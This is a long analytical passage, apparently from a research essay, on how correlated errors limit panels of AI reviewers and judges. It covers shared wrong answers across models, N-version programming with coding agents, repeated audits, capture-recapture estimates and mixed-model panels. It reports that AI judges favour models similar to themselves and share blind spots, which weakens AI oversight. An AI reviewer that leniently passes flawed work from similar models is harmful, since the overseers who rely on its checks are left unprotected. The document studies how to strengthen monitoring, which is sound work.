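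Models also share errors when they estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that errors correlated at 0.37 to 0.60 between different small models, and at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. In earlier work, the typical correlation among human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any correlation between forecasters' errors comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

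### Abler models err more alike

The largest survey of shared errors covers more than 350 models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, where picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models it was 42%, against 13% at random. (Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so some excess over random picking is to be expected.)

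This measure is of little use for a panel that only accepts or rejects, because all reviewers who miss an error give the same verdict. It is more useful for comparing a reviewer with the author of the work, because the reviewer is likely to approve a wrong answer that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. Each judge gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted mistakes it had also made. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

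Kim and colleagues then estimated how the rate of shared wrong answers varied with the models' characteristics. On Helm, having two models from the same company added about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. The expected rate rose from 60% to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

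CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and chose evenly among the wrong options, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split most of their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose differently.

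Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

Faulty answer keys could exaggerate this trend. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, and these false errors make up a larger share of the total for models that make few real ones. The audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error that the models shared by only about 5%. But those models were small and made many real errors, so the effect could be larger for the strongest models.

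Goel and colleagues' second experiment was closer to actual review. Nine AI judges read free-text answers from 39 models and marked each answer right or wrong without seeing an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

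All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, including models from other families. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it was between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

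### Programs written independently

Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make software safer by having several teams each write their own version of a program and letting the versions vote on each output. This method, N-version programming, relies on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests.

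Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

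About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also describes seemingly unrelated faults, in different parts of different programs, that caused failures on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, and that predictions based on independence could therefore be too optimistic.

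*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs; if the programs failed independently, the expected number would be 115. About 85 of those 115 expected coincidences come from a single poor program that failed 10,469 times, which makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. Among the 18 Python programs alone, there were 17 times as many coincidences as expected.

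Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost on a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three programming languages.

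Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But 10,296 of those 11,844 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so the majority was bound to be right. When two programs in a trio shared the geometric mistake, voting did not correct it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

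These experiments concern writing programs, not checking them. A reviewer might notice a mistake in someone else's code that it would have made itself, but a reviewer that misunderstood the geometry in the same way would probably miss the mistake.

### Why models err alike

One likely cause is shared training data. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can all learn the misconceptions that are common in it. But none of these studies isolates this effect, which would require comparing models that differ in little besides their training data.

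Developers also use similar methods. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same underlying architecture shared wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, after allowing for company and accuracy. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similarity was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which have had later training to follow requests. Switching to Mamba, a very different architecture, did not seem to be enough to make errors more diverse.

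Some models learn from the output of others, a practice known as distillation, and may copy their mistakes. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. In Kohli's panel, the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models reached only 0.44. Either distillation or shared data could explain such similarities between different companies' models.

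Finally, some items are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by simulating the judges separately on items with low, medium and high human disagreement. This explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. But human disagreement is a crude guide to what is hard for a model, because a question can be easy for people and still mislead every model. The geometric mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment shows that one difficult requirement can make programs from different companies fail. Ron and colleagues also traced a few other failures to a real ambiguity in the specification. Adding reviewers would not fix that, so the specification would need rewriting.

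Another explanation from Knight and Leveson is that compilers and tests may be better at catching one programmer's random slips than misunderstandings that many programmers share. This may be partly because, as they later argued, the people who write the tests are likely to share those misunderstandings. The faults that survive testing would then be mostly shared ones. AI reviewers usually receive code after it has passed its tests, so they may be looking for the faults on which their errors are most correlated.

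## How many reviewers are worth having?

If every error were equally easy to find, five independent reviewers that each catch 30% of faulty outputs would together catch 83.2% under the any-flag rule. But real errors range from obvious to nearly invisible, and once a few reviewers have found the obvious ones, those left for the next reviewer are mostly hard to find.

### Errors that differ in visibility

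Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built this idea into a model of programs that vote on their output. They defined each input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Unless every input is equally hard, two separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because a failure by one suggests that the input is hard. For one hypothetical population of programs, a majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but 17 under the model. In another example, seven versions failed less often than any larger number, because extra votes do harm on inputs that most programmers get wrong.

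Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to finding faults in a single program. Let θ be the visibility of an error, meaning the probability that one reading catches it. If separate readings of the same error are independent, *n* readings all miss it with probability (1 − θ)^n. The catch rate of an any-flag panel is therefore:

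1 − E[(1 − θ)^n]

E stands for the average over all errors. For two readings, the miss rate works out as:

E[(1 − θ)²] = (1 − E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the miss rate that independence predicts, and the second is the variance of visibility. Repeating one method therefore misses more errors than independence predicts, unless all errors are equally visible. Differences in visibility are also enough to correlate the misses of two readings, with φ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])).

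The table shows the catch rate for three sets of errors, each with an average visibility of 30%.

| Visibility of the errors | 1 reading | 2 readings | 5 readings | 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30% | 30% | 51% | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Half 50%, half 10% | 30% | 47% | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Half 60%, half 0% | 30% | 42% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

In the last row, no number of readings can catch more than half of the errors, and the fifth reading adds only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 in the middle row. The first column is the same for all three rows, so a developer can't work out how many reviewers to use from a single reviewer's catch rate.

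### Repeated readings of the same programs

The most detailed measurements for AI reviewers come from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Of these programs, 110 passed the visible tests but failed a stricter hidden set. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read those 110 and another 150 that had passed both sets, along with the specification and visible tests for each. A program counted as flagged if any of the auditor's readings reported a problem serious enough to block it.

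One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs and eight caught 30.0%, whereas eight independent readings would have caught 59.6%. The false-alarm rate also rose less than it would have with independent readings. Judging by Dong's figures, it was about 4.5% for one reading. Eight independent readings would have raised it to about 31%, but it rose only to 16.0%. Sound programs evidently differ in how suspicious they look, just as faulty ones differ in how easy their errors are to spot.

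The eighth reading still added 1.93 percentage points, so the catch rate had not levelled off. Of the 110 faulty programs, 17 were each flagged by only one of the eight readings. If the readings are in random order, that one reading has a one-in-eight chance of coming last, so the last reading adds an average of 17/8, or about 2.1, of the 110 programs.

Dong also tried other auditors and a changed instruction:

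| Auditor | Readings | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Terra, Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5 together | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with one added instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Pooling three model families caught more errors but increased false alarms even more. The gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate was 12 points for the pool, compared with 14 for eight readings by Terra alone. The pool was also less varied than its size suggests, because Dong's system ran the Claude models at temperature 0. Haiku's eight readings were therefore nearly identical and worth little more than one.

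The same setting limited Sonnet, whose catch rate rose by only 3 points over eight readings. Sonnet also graded few of its findings as serious. When Dong counted minor findings too, Sonnet caught 59.1% of the faulty programs and flagged 34.0% of the correct ones.

Terra's added instruction was to look for behaviour that the visible tests do not cover. It doubled the catch rate and widened the gap to 24 points. Eight readings with a better instruction caught 12.7 points more than the twenty pooled readings, at almost the same false-alarm rate. It is less clear whether the extra flags led to better code. In a smaller experiment where the author model revised its programs after one review, the instruction raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points, but that could be chance.

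Few of Terra's false alarms seem to have been real errors that the hidden tests missed. Dong repeated the eight readings on the correct programs, ran each flagged program on the inputs given in the findings, and compared its output with the reference solution's. Of the 20 flagged programs, two gave a different output, nine matched the reference on every input, and nine had findings with no usable input.

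Claude, an AI agent, designed, ran and analysed these studies under Dong's direction. The catch rates don't depend on Claude's judgement, because test results determined which programs were faulty. But the programs are short, one model wrote them all, and the 95% interval for the 30.0% figure runs from 20.0% to 40.7%.

### Merging several reviews of a pull request

The any-flag rule keeps every reviewer's false alarms. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead had a model merge the reviews, keeping the points it judged valid. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for substantive changes in half of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each pull request up to ten times, and one more model call merged the results.

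A single review found 13.9% of the changes that people had asked for, and ten merged reviews found 30.4%. Ten independent reviews would have found 78% if merging had kept every correct finding. About 17% of comments matched a requested change in both cases, so precision hardly changed. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 15.3% to 21.9%.

The first five reviews produced about four fifths of that improvement, while the cost rose in proportion to the number of reviews. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest five as a practical number. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly better than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (20.5% against 19.4%) and cost about a third less. Five reviews by Pro scored 23.8%.

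These scores are low partly because of how the benchmark defines an error. It counts a useful comment as wrong if no human reviewer had made it, and about two thirds of the requested changes concerned things like code structure, on which reviewers often disagree. The models also date from 2025, so the pattern of improvement is more informative than the absolute scores.

### Errors that no reading found

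In Dong's study, the twenty pooled readings left 57 of the 110 faulty programs unflagged. Forty readings by six kinds of auditor, one of them Terra with the added instruction, still left 32. More readings might still catch some of these errors. An error that a single reading has a 5% chance of catching has a 36% chance of being missed by all of twenty independent readings, so a set of rarely caught errors can look like a fixed limit on what reviewers can catch.

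Many of the 32 may not be errors that a reviewer could reasonably be expected to find. Two models judged that, for 25 of them, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. One of the two was the agent that had run the study. A third model, asked a similar question about the 57, gave a somewhat lower share. Reviewers did sometimes flag a program even when the specification left this unsettled. The two models put 68 of the 110 faulty programs in this category, and 43 of those were flagged in at least one of the forty readings.

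Dong tried to fix the specifications instead of adding reviewers. For 32 programs from the group of 57, Dong gave a model the inputs that caused the failures, and the model guessed the missing rule and added it to the specification. Terra then described the behaviour that the hidden tests expected in nine cases, compared with none under the original wording or a placebo of the same length. The guessed rule completely contradicted the hidden tests in 23 cases, none of which were among the nine successes. The successes involved only five different problems, so the evidence is weak (p = 0.06), but it suggests that some of the money for extra reviewers would be better spent on clearer specifications.

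### A different kind of check

Another way to catch errors with low visibility is to add a method that makes different errors easy to find. Littlewood and colleagues analysed an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing the programs. On average, a reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. Two readers together would miss 24.4%, more than the 18.1% expected if their misses were independent. A reader and a tester together would miss only 18.9%, even though testers were less effective on their own, because several of the faults that readers tended to miss were easy to find by testing.

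The model gives a general reason to mix methods. If two applications of method A leave as many errors as two applications of method B, applying each method once leaves fewer, unless every error is equally hard for both methods to catch, in which case it leaves the same number. When one method is much better than the other, repeating the better one can leave fewer errors than mixing them.

Dong compared a model auditor, Terra, with mechanical checks, which are fixed rules that a program applies, in two studies of scientific work. The first used 74 small computed results, each in a clean version and a faulty one. The mechanical check flagged all 49 faulty versions in which the report, results file and run log didn't match. It flagged none of the other 25, in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. Four readings by Terra flagged 23 of these 25, usually by working out the result from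 the code. Terra also flagged 12 clean versions, and in eight of them it had found real mistakes that Dong's agent made when preparing them.

The second study used 280 small tables of scientific data, half of which contained a planted fault. Terra read each table four times.

| | Faulty tables flagged, of 140 | Clean tables flagged, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | 92 | 0 |
| Terra | 65 | 4 |
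| Either | 112 | 4 |

Both methods missed 28 of the faulty tables, close to the 26 expected if their errors were independent. Terra mainly helped by catching mixed units and swapped columns. It flagged one table because three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres cannot have a mean radius of 1.6. But 20 of the 28 missed tables had the same fault, a shuffled column of results, which neither method ever detected. Two methods can therefore err almost independently on average and still both miss every error of one kind.

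In a third study, on scientific code, Terra worked without mechanical checks, and repeated readings raised the false-alarm rate more than the catch rate. One reading caught 61.7% of the faulty programs and flagged 19.8% of the correct ones. Eight readings added 11 percentage points to the catch rate and 16 to the false-alarm rate. For these figures, the task description named the step under review. When it described the whole research problem instead, eight readings flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because a program written for one step didn't solve the entire problem.

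### Estimating what nobody found

Without an answer key, a developer can't calculate a catch rate, but can use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. In software inspection, an error that one reviewer has found counts as marked. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that the method assumes the two inspections are independent.

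Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and share *m*, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the two reviewers found 14 different errors, so about one remains. For small counts, researchers often use the Chapman estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 14.9 here.

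Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the work contained five more errors that neither reviewer could find, the true total would be 20, but the three counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 15. In the visibility model, suppose that half of 100 errors have a visibility of 60% and the other half have none. Each reviewer finds 30 errors on average, and 18 of these are found by both, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 18, or 50, which leaves out every invisible error. If half the errors had a visibility of 50% and the other half 10%, the estimate would be about 69.

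Other problems push the estimate up. Reviewers told to look for different classes of bug will share few findings, even if together they miss little. False findings also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains this with an example from ecology, where errors in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If the first reviewer above also reported four errors that don't exist, the estimate would rise from 15 to 20. A second stage should therefore confirm the findings before anyone counts the overlap.

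Tests on human inspectors suggest that two reviewers are too few to estimate how many defects a document contains. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the capture-recapture method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. AI reviewers with correlated errors could well need more than four.

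A more direct way to find a shared blind spot is to take a random sample of the outputs that every reviewer accepted and check them with a different method. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) did this for four language-model systems that searched companies' annual filings for numerical limits in loan agreements. Other models read 220 of the filings in which all four systems had found nothing, and found such a limit in 16. The paper estimates that all four systems miss the same one in eight of the filings that contain a limit, so none of them can catch more than about 88%. In all 16 cases, the cause was a rule the four systems shared, such as the one that selected which passages the models received, so a fifth system with the same rules would have missed them too.

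### When to stop

One more reading is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it does plus its price. For an any-flag panel that stops at the first flag, the condition is:

s × g × M > (1 − s) × f × F + r × c

Here *s* is the share of outputs that are faulty, and *g* and *f* are the increases in the catch rate and the false-alarm rate from the new reading. *M* is the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *c* the cost of a reading. Only outputs that no earlier reading has flagged need the new one, and *r* is their share of all outputs.

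Dong's figures for Terra show that whether another reading is worthwhile depends on how many came before it. Suppose that one program in ten is faulty, a reading costs 10 cents and a false alarm costs $5 in wasted time. Per 1,000 programs, the first reading catches about 11 faulty ones and wrongly flags about 41 sound ones, so it pays for itself if a miss costs more than about $28. The eighth reading, which about 840 programs still need, catches about 2 more faulty ones and wrongly flags about 10 more sound ones, so it pays for itself only if a miss costs more than about $70.

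A developer can estimate *g* and *f* from a labelled sample, as Dong did, by counting the programs that exactly one reading flagged. Dividing that count by the number of readings gives the average number of programs that the last reading added. Under the visibility model, the next reading should add no more than that on average. Without labels, a developer can do the same calculation with confirmed errors to estimate how many new ones the last reading found, but not what share of all errors they represent.

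Stopping at the first reading that fails the test can be premature. Each reading adds fewer new false alarms than the last, as well as fewer new catches, and if the false alarms fall faster, a later reading may pass. Comparing the total costs of several panel sizes is safer.

The same condition applies to any other addition to the panel, with its own values for *g*, *f* and *c*. In Dong's study of data tables, adding the mechanical checks to Terra's four readings raised the catch rate from 46.4% to 80.0% with no extra false alarms. Such checks cost almost nothing to run, so once written, they are worth adding even when a miss does little harm.

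## Do reviewers from different models catch more errors?

Reviewers on a panel can use different models, as at Assembled, or different instructions, as at Anthropic. They can also use different methods, such as reading the code, running tests or applying fixed rules. Their evidence can differ too, so that one reviewer sees only the changed lines while another also has the specification or records of how the program behaves in use.

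People who argue for diverse groups often rely on a mathematical identity about averages and a theorem about groups that search for solutions.

### Disagreement in an average

Suppose three reviewers estimate how many bugs a program contains. Their estimates are 4, 8 and 12, and the true number is 9. The average estimate is 8, so its squared error is 1. The squared errors of the separate estimates are 25, 1 and 9, which average 11.67. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean, is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3, or 10.67. These figures fit an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

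squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

1 = 11.67 − 10.67

To derive it, we can write each reviewer's error as the estimate's difference from the group's mean, plus that mean's difference from the truth. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over the group because the estimates' differences from their mean add up to zero.

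The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It implies that if two panels have equally accurate members, the panel whose members disagree more has the more accurate average. But reviewers who disagree more may also be less accurate, so choosing them won't necessarily improve the panel. If the three estimates were 0, 8 and 16, the variance would be four times as large, at 42.67, but the reviewers' average squared error would rise by the same amount, to 43.67. The panel's estimate would still be 8, so it would gain nothing from the extra diversity. In both cases, the reviewer who estimated 8 would have done just as well alone.

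The identity is even less useful for verdicts of "faulty" or "sound". Reviewers can disagree about a faulty output only if some of them are wrong about it. A panel benefits when its members are wrong about different outputs, and the variance of their verdicts on a single output doesn't measure that.

### Random groups and groups of the best

Hong and Page (2004) claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a group picked at random can beat a group of the best individuals. Their simulation places 2,000 solutions on a circle and gives each one a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps 1, 4 and 11 checks the solution one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to an improvement. A solver's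 ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, until none of them can improve on the result.

Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to have steps in common, so they got stuck in the same places. With groups of twenty, the gap shrank to about one point because the larger groups of top solvers were more varied. Choosing solvers at random also lowered individual ability very little, since in a typical run the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

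Hong and Page added a theorem with four main assumptions:

- No solver ever ends at a worse solution than the one it started from.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- At every solution except the best one, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Under these assumptions, at some group sizes, a randomly drawn group of solvers outperforms the same number of top performers picked from a larger random draw. The same solver can be drawn many times.

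The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) gives an example with six different solvers. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best solution. The top fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, and they do no better than one copy. Thompson concludes that the theorem is irrelevant to hiring, since employers can't clone applicants. Developers can copy a model, so the example is less far-fetched for AI reviewers. But the theorem compares the copies with a group that always finds the best solution, and no real panel of reviewers is guaranteed to do that.

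Thompson also reproduced the simulation and then tested groups with the highest possible diversity score, which did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson argues that the random groups benefited from randomness, which often improves algorithms, and not from diversity.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) summarises the replies to Thompson. An extra condition about ties repairs an error in the theorem, and later work found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. Thompson's groups may have done badly because of the diversity score, which treats solvers with steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both use the same three steps. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) reports that most of the benefit of diversity in this model comes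 from how many different steps a group has, and that their order matters little.

Grim and colleagues confirmed that random groups usually beat groups of the "best" solvers, as they did on 97.6% of 1,000 circles, but question whether those solvers were experts. Steps 4 and 12 appeared in all nine top solvers on one circle, but in none of the top solvers on the next two. The values are random, so success on one circle doesn't predict success on another, and the top solvers were lucky. Grim and colleagues then gave neighbouring solutions similar values, which let skill carry over from one problem to similar ones. On these smoother circles, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups.

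*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) revises their assumptions to produce a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more when groups estimated a quantity and ability mattered more when they solved hard technical problems. Finding bugs seems closer to solving technical problems.

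A weak reviewer can make a panel's results worse by raising false alarms that the panel mistakes for real errors. This is another difference from the simulation, where a weak solver can do no harm because everyone recognises a better solution as soon as anyone finds it.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that diverse teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than any single system. They rely partly on Hong and Page's result and point out that the benefits of diversity don't depend on specifically human features. Their argument is reasonable for the search for new ideas, but Singer's earlier work with Grim gives a reason to doubt it when expertise carries over from one problem to the next.

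### Mixed panels on code

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues found that a panel of small models from different families judged answers better than one large model. But the panel also had more judges, so the improvement may not have come from the variety of models. The models are also long out of date.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, compared three panels on 100 short Python programs, each in a correct version and one with a planted bug. The first panel was three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, which gave identical verdicts. The second had three different Claude models, and the third mixed models from three developers.

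| Panel | Rule | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, three times | Any | 98% | 51% |
| Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All must flag | 88% | 10% |
| | Majority | 98% | 27% |
| | Any-flag | 99% | 54% |
| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B | All must flag | 83% | 25% |
| | Majority | 98% | 47% |
| | Any-flag | 100% | 79% |

Under majority rule, all three panels caught 98% of the bugs. The bugs were so easy that diversity had almost no room to raise the catch rate. The all-Claude panel raised far fewer false alarms than the mixed one, but it also had stronger models, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. Kadaboina therefore draws no conclusion about the effect of mixing families. The result does show that a more varied panel can be worse.

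Some of the flags counted as false alarms pointed to real bugs. A majority of the all-Claude panel flagged 5% of the programs labelled correct in one benchmark and 42% of those in another. Kadaboina found that some of the second benchmark's official solutions contain bugs that its tests don't reveal.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested pairs of models on 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests, keeping every finding that either model reported. Haiku 4.5 alone had an F1 score of 0.365, and adding a second model lowered it to between 0.304 and 0.333, depending on which model was added. They conclude that the models mostly find the same bugs, so a second model mostly adds false alarms.

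Kumar and colleagues' figures don't support this conclusion. Reported recall fell from 29.3% for Haiku alone to 22.6% when they added Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is impossible if the pair kept everything Haiku had found. Precision rose from 48.6% to 62.7%, although extra false alarms should have lowered it. They probably scored the pairs by a different method. They also list Haiku's correct and incorrect findings by programming language, and those counts imply a recall of about 17% and an F1 score of about 0.28. Every pair did better than that. The apparent loss may therefore come from the scoring method, and the study is weak evidence either way.

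### Reviewers from the author's family

A reviewer can also differ from the model that wrote the work, regardless of who else is on the panel. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this favouritism between model families. Judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) chose the better of two answers written by models from two different families in this group. No judge evaluated its own answers.

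A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared the scores that different judges gave each family's answers. Qwen's answers scored 62.0% with the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% with the other three, counting a tie as half a win. All four families scored higher with their own judge, by amounts ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

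Familiarity may explain part of the effect of family. Judges assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice as high a probability in answers from their own family as in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. The order of the answers was a bigger problem than family. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55% of cases.

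These judges chose between answers to open-ended questions, so the experiment didn't test whether they would miss more errors in work by models from their own family. The models are also old. Still, the experiment gives developers some reason to choose a reviewer from outside the author model's family, and doing so need not have a downside if an equally good model is available.

### Popular mistakes

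The clearest benefit from mixing models comes from a program-repair experiment in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025). Ten models from five families each wrote ten possible fixes for each of 525 bugs in real Java projects. The researchers then selected ten of the hundred fixes for each bug and ran the project's tests on them. A bug counted as fixed if at least one of the ten passed.

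| How the ten fixes were chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| All from the best single model | 112 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| The ten most similar to the other candidates | 22 to 25 |
| Ten that differ from each other | 152 to 167 |
| Perfect choice | 205 |

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the failure of the most similar fixes the "popularity trap". The scoring makes the trap look worse than it would in a vote for a single answer, because ten near-copies of one fix amount to little more than one attempt.

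The best diverse selection fixed 81% of the bugs that a perfect choice would have fixed, and achieved 59% of the possible improvement over the best single model. The paper's headline figure, 95% of what a perfect choice would achieve, comes from an easier set of bugs. On a third benchmark, where the models wrote programs from scratch, choosing for diversity did about as well as taking one program from each model.

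Diversity worked here because the tests could reject bad fixes, so an unusual fix that failed wasted only one of the ten places. In code review, a false bug report can waste hours of a programmer's time. A review panel therefore needs a similar filter, such as a second stage that checks each flag.

### Different evidence

Zietsman tested whether reviewers from different model families could fill gaps in each other's knowledge. Four AI reviewers each read five functions five times. Each function broke a field-specific rule that wasn't stated in the code or its comments. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap in every run. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q always missed it, and Claude described the swapped values as the official ones every time.

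A panel with Gemini would therefore have caught an error that the other three could not. But all four reviewers missed another error in every run, a violation of the medical coding rule that certain codes can never be a patient's principal diagnosis. Tests based on the written rules caught all five errors, though the comparison favors the tests because their author knew where the bugs were. Five functions are also too few to estimate how often a different model would help. Still, the coding error illustrates that adding different models won't help when none of them has learned the relevant rule, but giving one reviewer the rulebook might.

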